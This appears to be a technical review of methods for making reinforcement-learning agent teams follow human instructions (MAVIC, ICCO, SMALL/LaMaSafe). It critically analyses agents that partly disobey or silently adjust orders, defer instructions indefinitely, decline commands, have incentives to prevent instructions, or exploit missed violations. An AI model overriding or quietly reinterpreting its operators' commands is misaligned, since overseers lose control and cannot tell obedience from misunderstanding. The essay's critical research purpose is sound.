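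If the ban arrives just after the agent has gone left, the correction is 0.9 × 100 − 0.9 × (−50) = 135. The ordinary update contributes 0.9 × (−50) = −45, so the target is 90. The target is also 90 when no ban arrives, so the estimate for A is 90 for any β. For B, the correction and the ordinary update each contribute 36, so the target is 72. This is less than 90, so the agent goes left.

The correction also removes an incentive to prevent instructions, which Lin and colleagues do not discuss. The naive learner values A at 63 points when the person might speak and 90 when the person never does, so it would give up as much as 27 points to keep the person quiet. With the correction, the two values are equal, and the agent gains nothing by provoking or preventing instructions, even where its actions affect how likely they are.

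### Training with the correction

MAVIC extends existing actor-critic methods for macro-actions, such as those of Xiao and colleagues. While the agents act, the program records each macro-action chosen, its reward, and the history and context before and after it. If a macro-action is interrupted, the program records it with the rewards earned up to that point.

Training then goes through batches of these records. If the context stayed the same, the program leaves the reward unchanged. If it changed, the program computes the critic's value for the new history under both the old and new contexts, and adds the difference, multiplied by γ^τ, to the reward, where τ is the number of steps the macro-action lasted. The critic's estimate moves towards the corrected return. The actor becomes more likely to choose a macro-action if its corrected return was higher than the critic had predicted, and less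 likely if it was lower.

The critic must be able to value a situation under an instruction that is not in force, so it takes as input the agent's history and any instruction the program supplies. BERT, which is frozen (unchanged during training), encodes the instruction. A further layer shrinks this encoding, and the program joins the result to the agent's observations. One critic network handles all the contexts, so what it learns from one phrasing carries over to others with the same meaning. The networks are small, with 32 units per layer, and include a recurrent layer that summarises the agent's history.

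Because all contexts adjust the same network weights, a large penalty learned under a ban can still shift the estimates for similar situations without one, even though the correction keeps one context out of another's learning target. Errors in the critic also affect the target. Those in V(s′, c′) cancel if the same critic supplies both copies, but those in V(s′, c) remain, and they are likely to be largest for instructions that the agents have rarely met. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate estimates and that rare instructions may make the correction noisier.

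The formulas in Lin and colleagues' paper are not entirely consistent. The incoming value cancels as described above in the proof and in the actor's update rule, but the formula for the return that trains the critic omits the ordinary bootstrapped term, so nothing cancels −γ V(s′, c′). Taken literally, that formula would set A's target at a switch to 135 instead of 90 and B's to 36 instead of 72, and would overvalue the places where a ban does the most damage. The guarantees below hold only for the version in which the incoming value cancels.

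Lin and colleagues tried two simpler ways to keep contexts apart. The first gives each agent separate actors and critics for the base task and for instructions. It did worse than MAVIC, which they attribute to returns still bootstrapping from one mode into the other at each switch. The second keeps a single context for a whole episode, so no update crosses a boundary. But an agent that starts an episode under "don't move" soon learns to stand still, and from then on it sees only its starting position in those episodes. With random interruptions, the agent can receive the same instruction anywhere in the kitchen.

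### What the theorem guarantees

Lin and colleagues prove two results about the corrected problem. Their Lemma 1 states that the value of any policy in context c equals its value in a separate problem where c is the only context. The proof follows from the cancellation. With the correction, every possible next context contributes the same amount, R_c + γ^τ V(h′, c), where h′ is the history at the next decision, so the context probabilities, which sum to 1, drop out of the equation.

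By Theorem 1, a policy that is optimal in the corrected problem is also optimal in each separate problem. If another policy did better in context c alone, by Lemma 1 it would also do better in the corrected problem, so the first policy could not have been optimal. A single policy can be the best in every context because it receives the context as an input and can behave differently in each.

Both results assume exact values, and the proof of Lemma 1 also assumes that an instruction's arrival does not change the probabilities of the next situation. This holds for one-step actions, but an instruction that stops a six-step walk after two steps leaves the agent somewhere it would not otherwise have made a choice. V(h′, c) is then the value of making a new choice there, which is not exactly the value of finishing the walk. The difference should be small if the agent can choose the same walk again.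 The theory also gives the whole team one reward in each context, whereas in the experiments only the agent that received the instruction receives the penalty.

Training also may not produce an optimal policy. Lin and colleagues argue that MAVIC converges because the underlying actor-critic method does, and that it therefore reaches a policy that is optimal in every context. This is the weakest part of the theory, since agents that learn independently with neural networks may converge to a poor combination of policies or never converge.

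Even a team that did reach the optimum would treat each context as if it lasted forever. This protects the base task but is inefficient around a switch. Suppose a ban on the left board usually lifts after three steps, and the right board is eight steps away. The best plan is to wait beside the left board. An agent that has learned the value of a permanent ban assigns no value to waiting for it to lift, so it sets off for the right board. The problem is worse with "Don't get the tomato". If that ban were permanent, nobody could ever deliver the dish, so the agents have no reason to prepare the other ingredients apart from small rewards, such as 10 points for chopping the lettuce. Lin and colleagues' main measure of base-task return misses such losses because it comes from runs without instructions.

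The theorem guarantees the best policy for R_c, which the designer specifies, so it doesn't guarantee obedience either. If the penalty is too small to outweigh the reward for the big box, the best policy under a ban is still to push, and MAVIC would preserve that policy. For every class of instruction, the designer has to decide in advance what counts as obeying and make obeying worth more than anything the agents could gain by disobeying.

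### The difference from reward shaping

Adding a term to the reward in order to steer learning is an old technique called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one form of it is safe. The designer gives each state a potential Φ (phi), such as its closeness to the goal, and adds the discounted change in potential at each step:

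F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potentials of all states between the first and last cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that, in tasks of limited length, the potential of the last state must be zero. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Shaping may therefore speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

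Lin and colleagues say that their correction is fundamentally different from potential-based shaping because it depends on the current policy and changes the bootstrapping target directly, whereas a potential is fixed. The point about policy dependence has weakened since 1999, because a term can now depend on the learner's own estimates and still be ordinary shaping. The safety guarantee also covers potentials that change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists potentials derived from value estimates as a separate family of methods.

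A better reason for the distinction is that MAVIC is meant to change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping cannot do that. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action available in s. In the example, it would turn 63 and 64.8 into 63 − Φ(s) and 64.8 − Φ(s), so the agent would still go right. MAVIC's correction has to reverse that preference.

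### Corrective rewards under another name

The correction has the same form as the corrective reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke published in 2017:

corrective reward: V*(R) − V(R′)  
MAVIC: γ [ V(s′, c) − V(s′, c′) ]

MAVIC includes the discount factor because the correction applies to the step before the switch. It uses the critic's estimate of the current policy's value, whereas V* assumes the best possible policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke's more general definition also allows the agent's own estimates, and their correction for Sarsa includes the discount factor, so MAVIC matches these two even more closely.

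Lin and colleagues do not cite this work; they say that research on backdoor attacks inspired their method. In such an attack, someone tampers with the rewards during training to give a normal-looking policy a second, hidden behaviour. Like Lin and colleagues, the attacker wants one policy to pursue two objectives without either spoiling the other, though for a very different purpose.

MAVIC goes beyond the earlier proposal. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved their result for a single agent that knows how its world works and changes its reward once, at a fixed time. MAVIC handles repeated switches at random moments, in both directions, for teams that learn by trial and error with macro-actions. It also keeps the correction in the training program, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's agent plans with the corrective reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that their arrangement is not stable, because the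 agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction, and they suggest a slightly smaller deduction for the new reward to make it more stable. A kitchen agent cannot delete the correction, because the finished policy runs without it.

Because of this similarity, MAVIC shares the known weaknesses of corrective rewards. An agent trained to the optimum with MAVIC has no reason to prepare for an instruction, even a very likely one, or to protect the channel that delivers its instructions.

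### Time limits as interruptions

Another close relative comes from a routine problem in training. Programmers usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start again, so that the agent sees more varied situations. If the program treats the cut-off as a real ending, it records that nothing of value lay beyond it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to keep bootstrapping at the cut-off:

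target at a real ending: r  
target otherwise, including at a time limit: r + γ V(s′)

They tested this in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move subtracted a point and the program stopped every episode after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-off as a real ending always headed for the nearer goal, but with the new rule it learned to head for the more valuable one. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found significant improvements from the same change, especially on two simulated walking robots that often reached the time limit.

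Pardo and colleagues note that the rule is valid whatever cuts an episode short. If we split the kitchen team's experience at every change of instruction and treat each piece as an unfinished episode in its own context, the rule gives the target R_c + γ V(s′, c), which is MAVIC's target. The value under the incoming instruction never enters the calculation, so it doesn't have to be cancelled.

The comparison also reveals a problem with a simplification in an appendix to Lin and colleagues' paper. Assuming that no second instruction interrupts the first, they reduce the return under an instruction to the rewards collected before it ends. This treats the end of the instruction as a true terminal state, the mistake Pardo and colleagues set out to correct. If an agent sent for the lettuce had covered four of the six steps when the instruction expired, it would get no credit for being close. The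 simplification would also conflict with Theorem 1, under which the agent values each context as if it never ended.

Pardo and colleagues recommend their rule only when the time limit exists to make training easier. If the limit is part of the task, as in a match of fixed length, they recommend telling the agent how much time remains so that it can plan for the end. The same test could apply to instructions. Random bans that a program issues to teach obedience exist for training, so a correction like MAVIC's suits them. For the robot that someone switches off every night at two o'clock, the interruption is part of the job, and the robot would do better if it could observe the time.

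## ICCO: robots trained to balance an instruction against the task

Lin and colleagues give an instruction priority for as long as it is in force. In *ICCO* (Instruction-Conditioned Coordinator), Yano, Shibata and colleagues (2025) instead train robots to balance the instruction against the task. They argue that an instruction may omit or even contradict what the task requires. Someone who tells the robots to "move to center" probably still wants them to protect the base. A robot with nothing else to do should therefore set off at once, but a robot next to an invader should deal with it first and then follow the instruction.

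The test takes place on a simulated field 6.5 metres square, with three robots, six resources and one invader. The robots earn points by carrying resources to a home base and by running into the invader before it reaches the base. A new resource appears whenever a robot picks one up. Each robot detects only what is within 65 centimetres of it, an area of about 3% of the field, so a robot that interprets "move to center" on its own can't tell whether a teammate is already guarding the base.

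### From a sentence to the robots' movements

A language model first turns the instruction into waypoints, a series of positions for each robot to pass through. Yano and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They gave it the starting positions and told it to comply strictly with the instruction and to explain the movement before listing the waypoints. They left the task out of this prompt, so any softening of the instruction has to happen later.

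That is the job of the coordinator, a neural network that receives the waypoints v and the state s of the whole field. It sends each robot i a message z_i, which consists of numbers rather than words. The robot's own policy then chooses the action with the highest estimated value, given the robot's history τ_i and the message:

messages: z drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on s and v  
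action of robot i: the action a with the highest Q_i(τ_i, a | z_i)

The robots never receive the waypoints themselves, and they don't communicate with each other. Only the coordinator has both the instruction and the invader's position, so it has to do most of the work of balancing the instruction against the task.

ICCO's design comes from a system without human instructions. In *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave a "coach" a view of the whole map and let it send each player a message every four steps. In a similar resource-collection task with five players, the coached team averaged 175.6 points, more than a comparable team without a coach (96.9) and one in which every player could see the whole map (157.4). ICCO adds the person's waypoints to the coach's input.

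The coordinator and the robots' policies learn together through QMIX, a standard method for training cooperative teams. QMIX combines the robots' value estimates into one estimate for the team, so that the action each robot rates highest also contributes most to the team's estimate.

During training, a program draws new random waypoints around each robot's current position every four steps, without using a language model. This avoids running a language model thousands of times and keeps the policies from depending on anyone's wording. But random waypoints close to a robot may not prepare it for an instruction like "go right", which can produce a route across the whole field. The robots also always have waypoints to follow, so they never train with an empty instruction context. Yano and colleagues also tested them with instructions, so their return on the base task without instructions is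 unknown.

### The price of disobedience

The reward is the sum of a task part and an instruction part:

r = r_task + r_inst

| Event | Task reward |
|---|---|
| Picking up a resource | 5 |
| Releasing it at the home base | 1 |
| Hitting an invader | 4 |
| An invader reaches the home base | −4 |

r_inst = 1.3 × (e_cossim + 0.1 × e_dist)

The first term in the brackets compares the robot's direction of movement with the direction of its route. It is 1 if the robot moves along the route, 0 if it moves at right angles to it and −1 if it moves in the opposite direction. The second term is the robot's distance from the nearest waypoint. The published formula adds this distance, which would reward a robot for straying, so presumably it is meant to be subtracted. Its weight is small either way. If the unit is metres, each extra metre changes the reward by 0.13 points per step.

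These weights determine when a robot should disobey. Hitting an invader that would otherwise reach the base is worth 4 − (−4) = 8 points. A robot gives up 1.3 points for each step at right angles to its route and 2.6 for each step backwards. Ignoring discounting and the distance term, it should go after the invader if this takes up to six steps sideways or three backwards, either of which gives up at most 7.8 points. Seven steps sideways would give up 9.1 points, so the robot should then keep to its route and let the invader through.

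Resources justify less of a detour. A robot gets 5 points for picking up a resource and only 1 for taking it home, so a single step against the instruction loses more points than the delivery earns. If a robot can carry only one resource at a time, as in Liu and colleagues' version, delivering it also frees the robot to earn another 5 points. Even so, robots trained on this sum should defend more readily than they collect when the instruction leads them away from the base.

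### Making the robots respond to the coordinator

A coordinator is useless if the robots ignore its messages. Yano and colleagues therefore follow Liu and colleagues in adding a term to the training objective that raises the mutual information between the messages and the robots' subsequent behaviour. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is too hard to compute exactly for whole stretches of behaviour, so the program maximises a lower bound:

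I(z; ζ, s, v) ≥ E[ log q(z | ζ, s, v) ] + H(z | s, v)

Here ζ (zeta) is what the robots observe and do over the next few steps, and q is an extra network that predicts from ζ which message the coordinator sent. H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the messages are.

The real messages are continuous, but an example with two possible messages shows how the term works. If the coordinator picks each with equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit. When each message leads to recognisably different behaviour, q gives the correct message a probability of 1, so its logarithm (to base 2) is 0 and the sum is 1 bit. When the robots ignore the messages, q can only give each a probability of one half, so the logarithm is −1 and the sum is 0. A coordinator that always sent the same message would also score 0, because its entropy would be 0.

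The term makes the robots respond to the coordinator, but only r_inst rewards obedience to the person. Both parts of the formula take the waypoints v as given, so a coordinator that ignored them could score just as well on this term.

The term made a large difference. When Yano and colleagues removed it, the robots no longer collected resources or defended the base effectively, even though they still had a coordinator. Liu and colleagues found a smaller benefit in 2021. Without the term, their coached team did about as well as the team with a full view, and it did better with the term.

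### Obedient teams that neglected the task

In the first test, a program replaced the language instructions with waypoints, drawn within one quarter of the field for 145 steps, then within the next quarter, and so on for 580 steps in total. Yano and colleagues ran 20 such trials and describe the first quarter in detail. Robots trained with QMIX alone stayed in the right area but didn't bring resources home or stop invaders, and giving every robot the full state of the field did not solve the problem. The ICCO robots stayed roughly within the area and did both jobs.

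For the second test, GPT-4o translated four instructions: form a line on the right, form a line at the top, gather at the centre, and spread out from the centre. Gathering at the centre suits the task because invaders head there. Under this instruction, the ICCO robots gathered closer to the centre, collected more and stopped more invaders than the QMIX robots with full state. The other three instructions conflict with the task. The QMIX robots with full state followed them but largely failed to collect or defend, whereas the ICCO robots defended successfully but collected less well. One would expect this pattern from the weights.

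Over 20 trials ICCO also earned a higher total reward than the QMIX team. Both had the same task and instruction rewards to learn from, so obeying instructions doesn't fully explain the QMIX team's poor result. The team failed to learn a better balance between the task and the instructions that was possible under those rewards.

### Could a better prompt replace the coordinator?

Yano and colleagues also tried leaving out the coordinator and telling the language model about the task. In a longer prompt, they listed the rewards and the positions of the robots, resources and invader, and asked for routes on which collecting would not interfere with defence. Robots trained with QMIX then acted on the resulting waypoints. In a second version, the robots' own training left out the task reward, so the task affected their behaviour only through the language model. The table gives the averages and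 spreads over 20 trials.

| Method | Picks | Collections | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCO | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 3.7 ± 1.8 | 10.5 ± 2.9 |
| Task prompt with QMIX | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 3.0 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 3.2 |
| Task prompt with QMIX, no task reward | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 1.1 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 1.7 |

ICCO has the highest average in every column, but its lead over the first prompted version is clear only in defences. If the spreads are standard deviations between trials, that lead of 3.7 is nearly four times its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in a difference. The lead in collections is about 1.3 times its standard error and the lead in picks is less than one standard error, so either could easily be due to chance. The team without a task reward did clearly worse than both others on all three measures. If all 20 trials used the same trained policies, the spreads don't show how much the results would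 vary if the robots were trained again.

Under the task rewards, the counts in the table total 73.7 points for ICCO and 55.7 for the first prompted version, before any deductions for invaders that reached the base. Defence accounts for 14.8 points of the 18-point difference.

Yano and colleagues conclude that a language model with a task-aligned prompt cannot replace the coordinator, but this is a stronger claim than their test supports. The language model planned its routes from the initial positions, while the coordinator kept receiving the current state of the field. The prompt required a real-time response to invaders, which no model can provide with a route fixed in advance. The comparison would be fairer if the language model could revise its waypoints as the invader moved.

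### What the total reward conceals

None of these tests gives instruction compliance as a separate figure. The total reward can't replace it, because a team could raise its total by obeying more and defending less, or the other way round. Ten successful defences earn 40 points, about the same as 31 steps straight along the route.

The table of picks, collections and defences doesn't settle this either. Yano and colleagues considered instruction-following already established and counted only task results, so ICCO's extra defences may have come partly from obeying less. For the earlier tests, they describe the robots' paths and say ICCO kept the robots "approximately" within the designated area. By contrast, Lin and colleagues report compliance and base-task return separately.

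A plain compliance rate would be a crude measure for ICCO, since a robot that stops an invader and then goes right as instructed has obeyed, but late. The delay before each robot complies and its final distance from where it should be would be more informative. Reported next to the task counts, these measures would show how much obedience the robots gave up for each extra defence.

The weights also fix the penalty for disobedience before anyone gives an instruction. Waypoints encode positions but not urgency, so given "go right now, someone is hurt" or "drift to the right when you can", the robots may well follow the same route and be as likely to leave it. To get stricter obedience, the designer would have to raise the factor of 1.3 and train the robots again.

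### Physical robots

Yano and colleagues also ran the trained policies on four-legged Unitree Go1 robots fitted with grippers, with a small wheeled robot as the invader. According to the *ICCO* project page, after the instruction "Go right", robots in the upper part of the field prioritised defence, those in the lower part prioritised collecting, and those on the right prioritised the instruction itself. After "Move top", all of them moved up and dealt with invaders on the way.

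The demonstration shows that the policies can run on hardware, but Yano and colleagues give no success rates for it. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robots, resources and invader, and a ready-made controller did the grasping. Outside a laboratory, the coordinator would need another way to observe the whole field. Yano and colleagues expect that harder jobs, such as carrying an object together, might go worse in reality than in simulation.

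*Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (Morad, Blumenkamp and colleagues, 2024) did measure results on physical robots, but it gave each robot its own sentence, such as "navigate to the left edge". The robots received new destinations every 30 seconds, and a task counted as solved if they came, on average, within 25 centimetres of their destinations. With the best training method, five robots solved 19 of 20 tasks with familiar commands and 18 of 20 with new ones. They had learned to make way for each other when their paths crossed.

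The robots were rewarded only for reaching the destination smoothly and avoiding collisions. The results show that they understood the commands, but because they had no other task, the results don't show how much obeying would reduce a team's performance on its own objective. Yano and colleagues object that commanding every robot separately is too much work for one person. In ICCO, the person gives one sentence to the whole team but has less control over which robot does what.

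### Should a coordinator soften an order?

The argument for deliberate partial compliance is strongest when the machine has information that the person lacks. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a guide dog that refuses to step into the road because a car is coming. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a game in which a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or refuses. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell which actions are harmful. The follower earns a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless one. Its best strategy is to obey unless the action is harmful, and if a safe path exists, the leader reaches the goal.

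This result depends on a follower that is always right about harm and an environment that doesn't change. Even then, Hornig and Mirsky find "safety traps", situations from which no safe action leads to the goal. A guide dog on a traffic island might rightly refuse every crossing and never get its handler home. The follower in the game prefers such a trap because it earns a point for each harmful command it refuses.

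ICCO's coordinator has a similar informational advantage over a person who hasn't noticed the invader. But the person may have noticed it and still want the robots on the right, perhaps because someone is about to walk through the left half of the field. The coordinator can't tell these cases apart and applies the same weights to both. The reward also sets no deadline for obeying, so a robot that keeps finding invaders within reach can put off the instruction indefinitely.

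Mirsky's model of justified disobedience ends with mediation, in which the machine proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command. ICCO adjusts the order without telling anyone, so a person who says "go right" and sees one robot stay behind can't tell whether it is defending the base or has misunderstood. Agents trained for the video game Honor of Kings go further than ICCO and decline some commands altogether.

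## SMALL and LaMaSafe: prohibitions treated as constraints

In ICCO, the designer sets the penalty for disobedience before training. For a prohibition, it may be easier to set a tolerable number of violations and let training find the penalty. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, take this approach with rules in ordinary English, such as "keep left unless overtaking". Their method, SMALL (short for the paper's title), turns each rule into a cost the team must limit. They test it on LaMaSafe, a set of environments they built for the purpose.

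### A limit on violations

A constrained Markov game has the usual parts of a team task: agents, states, joint actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a shared reward and a discount factor. It adds a cost function, kept separate from the reward, and a budget d. The team looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected discounted sum of rewards and J_c that of costs. Normally an engineer writes the cost function by hand. In SMALL, a program draws a written rule at the start of each episode and derives the costs from its text.

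To handle the limit, SMALL maximises a Lagrangian objective, which subtracts the costs from the reward:

J_r(π) − λ J_c(π)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. The usual procedure raises λ when the agents exceed the budget and lowers it when they stay below:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Suppose that crossing a hazard pool earns 100 points with four violations, going round it earns 90 with none, and the budget is one violation. Crossing is worth 100 − 4λ, so it is better than going round as long as λ is below 2.5. If λ starts at 1 and the step size η (eta) is 0.2, the agents cross, exceed the budget by three, and λ rises by 0.6. After three such rounds λ is 2.8, crossing is worth 88.8, and the agents go round. They are now one below the budget, so λ falls by 0.2 a round until it reaches 2.4 and crossing is better again. λ then cycles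 through 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4, and the agents cross in one round out of four. They average exactly one violation and 92.5 points per round.

No fixed value of λ would reliably produce this result. Below 2.5 the agents always cross and above it they never do, so a programmer who stops training and keeps the latest policy may get a team that breaks the rule every time. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that better tuning doesn't always help. Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the area between them. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns this. They instead give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ after training. SMALL's policy receives the encoded rule but not λ.

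It is also unclear how much λ changes in SMALL. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) list a multiplier of 0.78 and a learning rate of 0.00001, but no budget. If 0.78 is the starting value and the agents exceed the budget by 20 at each update, a thousand updates would raise λ by only 0.2. The penalty would then be nearly fixed, like the one Lin and colleagues imposed for forbidden kitchen tools.

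### From a sentence to a cost

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, built a forerunner for a single agent. It compared the rule with a description of the scene and charged a cost of 1 whenever the two were similar enough. SMALL adds a separate check for violations. The predicted cost for each agent at each step is

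ĉ = v × max(0, similarity score)

where v is 1 if a language model judges that the agent has broken the rule, and 0 otherwise.

First, a language model shortens the rule to one clear sentence, removing superfluous words and replacing synonyms with standard terms. A mistake at this step affects all the later ones. If "keep left unless overtaking" becomes "keep left", for example, the agents may be penalised every time they overtake lawfully.

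A hand-written program then describes each agent's surroundings in words. If the program leaves something out, neither of the later models can use it. In the 2024 version, the description of the grid world includes "Hazard detected!" whenever an agent stands on lava, water or grass, even if the rule allows that terrain. This could mislead the model that flags violations.

An encoder based on BERT then measures how similar the shortened rule and the description are. Wang and colleagues trained it on sets of three rules, two with the same meaning and one with another, to reduce

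max(0, α + distance between the matching rules − distance to the other rule)

This reaches zero once the other rule is farther away than the matching one by at least the margin α.

Similarity shows whether a scene is related to a rule, but not whether an agent has broken it. For example, "avoid water" is similar to both "agent is on a water tile" and "agent is next to a water tile". Encoders also tend to miss the word "not". According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), they place "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" close together, and most of the general-purpose encoders in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed a simple negation test. SMALL's extra training may not fix this, because it contrasts rules about different things, such as blue circles and collisions, rather than a ban with a permission.

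The violation check is therefore crucial. For this check, Wang and colleagues use Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that takes the rule and the description and outputs yes or no. The table shows the effect its errors would have under the rule "avoid water", using invented similarity scores and λ = 3.

| Agent's situation | Similarity | Flag | Predicted cost | Price in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
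| On water, flagged | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| On water, missed | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next to water | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On permitted lava, wrongly flagged | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

False alarms make the agents too cautious. Missed violations are worse, because an agent that breaks the rule undetected keeps the reward and incurs no penalty, so training makes the behaviour more frequent. The budget also limits predicted costs, not real violations. If every detected violation scores 0.8, a budget of 4 allows five of them (ignoring discounting), plus any number that the model misses.

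This may have happened in a 2024 comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which SMALL sometimes did better than similar methods that learned from the true costs. They conjecture that the cost module had accepted risky but high-reward actions, such as passing close to a hazard, and suggest that this may encourage "bold strategies". From the rule writer's point of view, an agent that gains reward from such errors is disobeying.

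### The three LaMaSafe environments

LaMaSafe has two to five agents, while earlier benchmarks for written rules, such as HazardWorld, had only one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld.

In LaMaSafe-Grid, two agents each look for a ball among patches of lava, water and grass. A ball is worth 3 points at the start, and its value falls steadily to 0.3 over an episode of up to 300 steps. Entering forbidden terrain or colliding adds 1 to the cost. Obeying the prohibitions reduces the reward only slightly, since a 30-step detour loses about 0.3 points. One layout scatters the hazards at random, and the other fills the grid with lava except for a single winding path.

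LaMaSafe-Goal is a continuous world in which robots move to targets for 1,000 steps while avoiding blue circles, green cubes and each other. The three robot types are a simple point, a car and a four-legged "ant". The three difficulty levels have different numbers of obstacles. The published reward formula, minus the squared distance to the target, can never exceed zero, but the reported rewards are positive, so the experiments must have used a different formula.

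In LaMaSafe-Highway, five learning cars share a road with five others for 50 steps. Each earns 0.2 points per step for not crashing and up to 0.8 for speed, rising from nothing at 20 metres per second to the full amount at 30. A collision costs 5 and a broken traffic rule costs 1. The rules come from the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, the official British guidance:

- Rule 264: keep in the left lane unless overtaking.
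- Rule 265: vehicles with trailers and certain heavy vehicles may not use the right-hand lane where there are three or more.
- Rule 267: overtake only on the right, and only when it is safe and legal.
- Rule 268: do not overtake on the left.

These rules conflict more directly with the task. A car stuck behind another at 25 metres per second earns 0.6 points a step instead of 1, so ten steps at full speed earn 4 extra points. The rules also have exceptions, which the shortening step might delete. Rule 268, for example, lets drivers in congested traffic keep up with the traffic in their lane even if they pass cars on their right.

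### Results

Wang and colleagues added SMALL to two standard actor-critic methods for training teams, MAPPO and HAPPO. HAPPO is designed for agents with different policies. For comparison, they also trained both methods without SMALL, giving them the encoded rule as an input but no penalty for breaking it. A rule applied in every episode, including those used to measure reward.

Violations fell substantially in all three environments with both SMALL-MAPPO and SMALL-HAPPO. Rewards were about the same as without SMALL in the grid and remained competitive in robot navigation, but on the highway they dropped by about 10–15% in some cases. Most of these results appear only as bar charts. Wang and colleagues give exact figures only for HAPPO with two ant robots on the easy level, in a table that includes versions of SMALL with one part removed. Each figure is an average with its spread, and the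 main comparisons used three training runs.

| Method | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO alone | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL-HAPPO | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| Random numbers in place of the encoded rule | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
| No extra training of the encoder | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
| No language model, encoder only | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |
| Raw descriptions of the scene | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |
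| No violation flag in the cost formula | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |

SMALL cut the violation cost by 74% and the reward by 7%. If the spreads are standard deviations across three runs, the drop in violation cost is about five times its standard error, but the drop in reward is only half its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The last row supports the suspicion about similarity scores. Without the flag, agents are penalized for merely being near a hazard, and they lose more than half of their reward with little or no gain in safety. The row without a language model is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues describe that variant in almost the same way as the one without the flag, but its results are very different. Perhaps it also omitted the step that shortens the rule.

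The figures for SMALL-HAPPO and its last four variants match those in the 2024 version, which lists Llama3-8B as the model for flagging violations. They therefore provide little evidence about Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth of the size.

HAPPO alone is also a weak baseline because it had no reason to obey. The comparison mainly confirms that agents ignore a rule when breaking it carries no penalty. The 2024 comparison with true costs was a harder test. With four ant robots on the hard level, SMALL's violations converged to a level similar to that of the versions using true costs, and most SMALL versions performed about as well as those counterparts or slightly worse. The predicted costs were a reasonable substitute for hand-written ones, at least for that prohibition.

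### Did the agents follow the text?

Wang and colleagues take the result with random numbers as proof that SMALL's success comes from understanding language. The result shows that the encoded rule has to carry some meaning, because random numbers also corrupt the similarity scores. But it doesn't show that the agents would behave differently under different rules.

In the 2024 version, the rules varied much more in wording than in what they prohibited. All 83 rules for the grid forbid water and allow lava and grass, so the layout filled with lava has no forbidden terrain, and agents may leave its winding path at any time. The rules for robot navigation all amount to avoiding blue hazards and collisions, though some are cryptic, such as "Do not tread where the clouds have settled on the ground." An agent that ignored the text and always kept away from blue circles and other robots would have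 obeyed all of these navigation rules. If the 2026 experiments used the same lists, only the highway rules tested whether agents adapt to different prohibitions.

A better test would forbid water in one episode and lava in the next, and then remove the rule. Agents that still avoided water would have the same fault as the kitchen team that avoided the tomato when there was no ban. SMALL's base-task return without instructions is unknown, so its reward figures can't rule out that fault.

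### Rules that arrive midway

Each rule lasts for a whole episode, so these experiments contain no interruptions and don't show whether a prohibition can override something an agent is already doing. Like Lin and colleagues' variant with one context per episode, the design avoids cross-contamination within an episode.

The encoded rule is only an input to the policy, so one could still replace it mid-episode. But if someone forbids lava when an agent is halfway across a lava field, the agent may not know how to get out. Agents trained under that ban from the first step would rarely have been in that position, so they would have had little practice at escaping it. Adjusting λ at that point wouldn't help either, because it changes the penalty during training and doesn't affect the choices of a finished policy.

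### What a budget permits

A team may stay within its violation budget and still break the rule. An average of one violation per episode could mean one in every episode, or a hundred in one episode out of a hundred. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, distinguish limits on averages from safety at every step. They consider averages suitable for resources such as power, where a brief spike does no harm. Averages are less suitable for a ban on a cutting board with a loose blade, where a single violation could cause injury.

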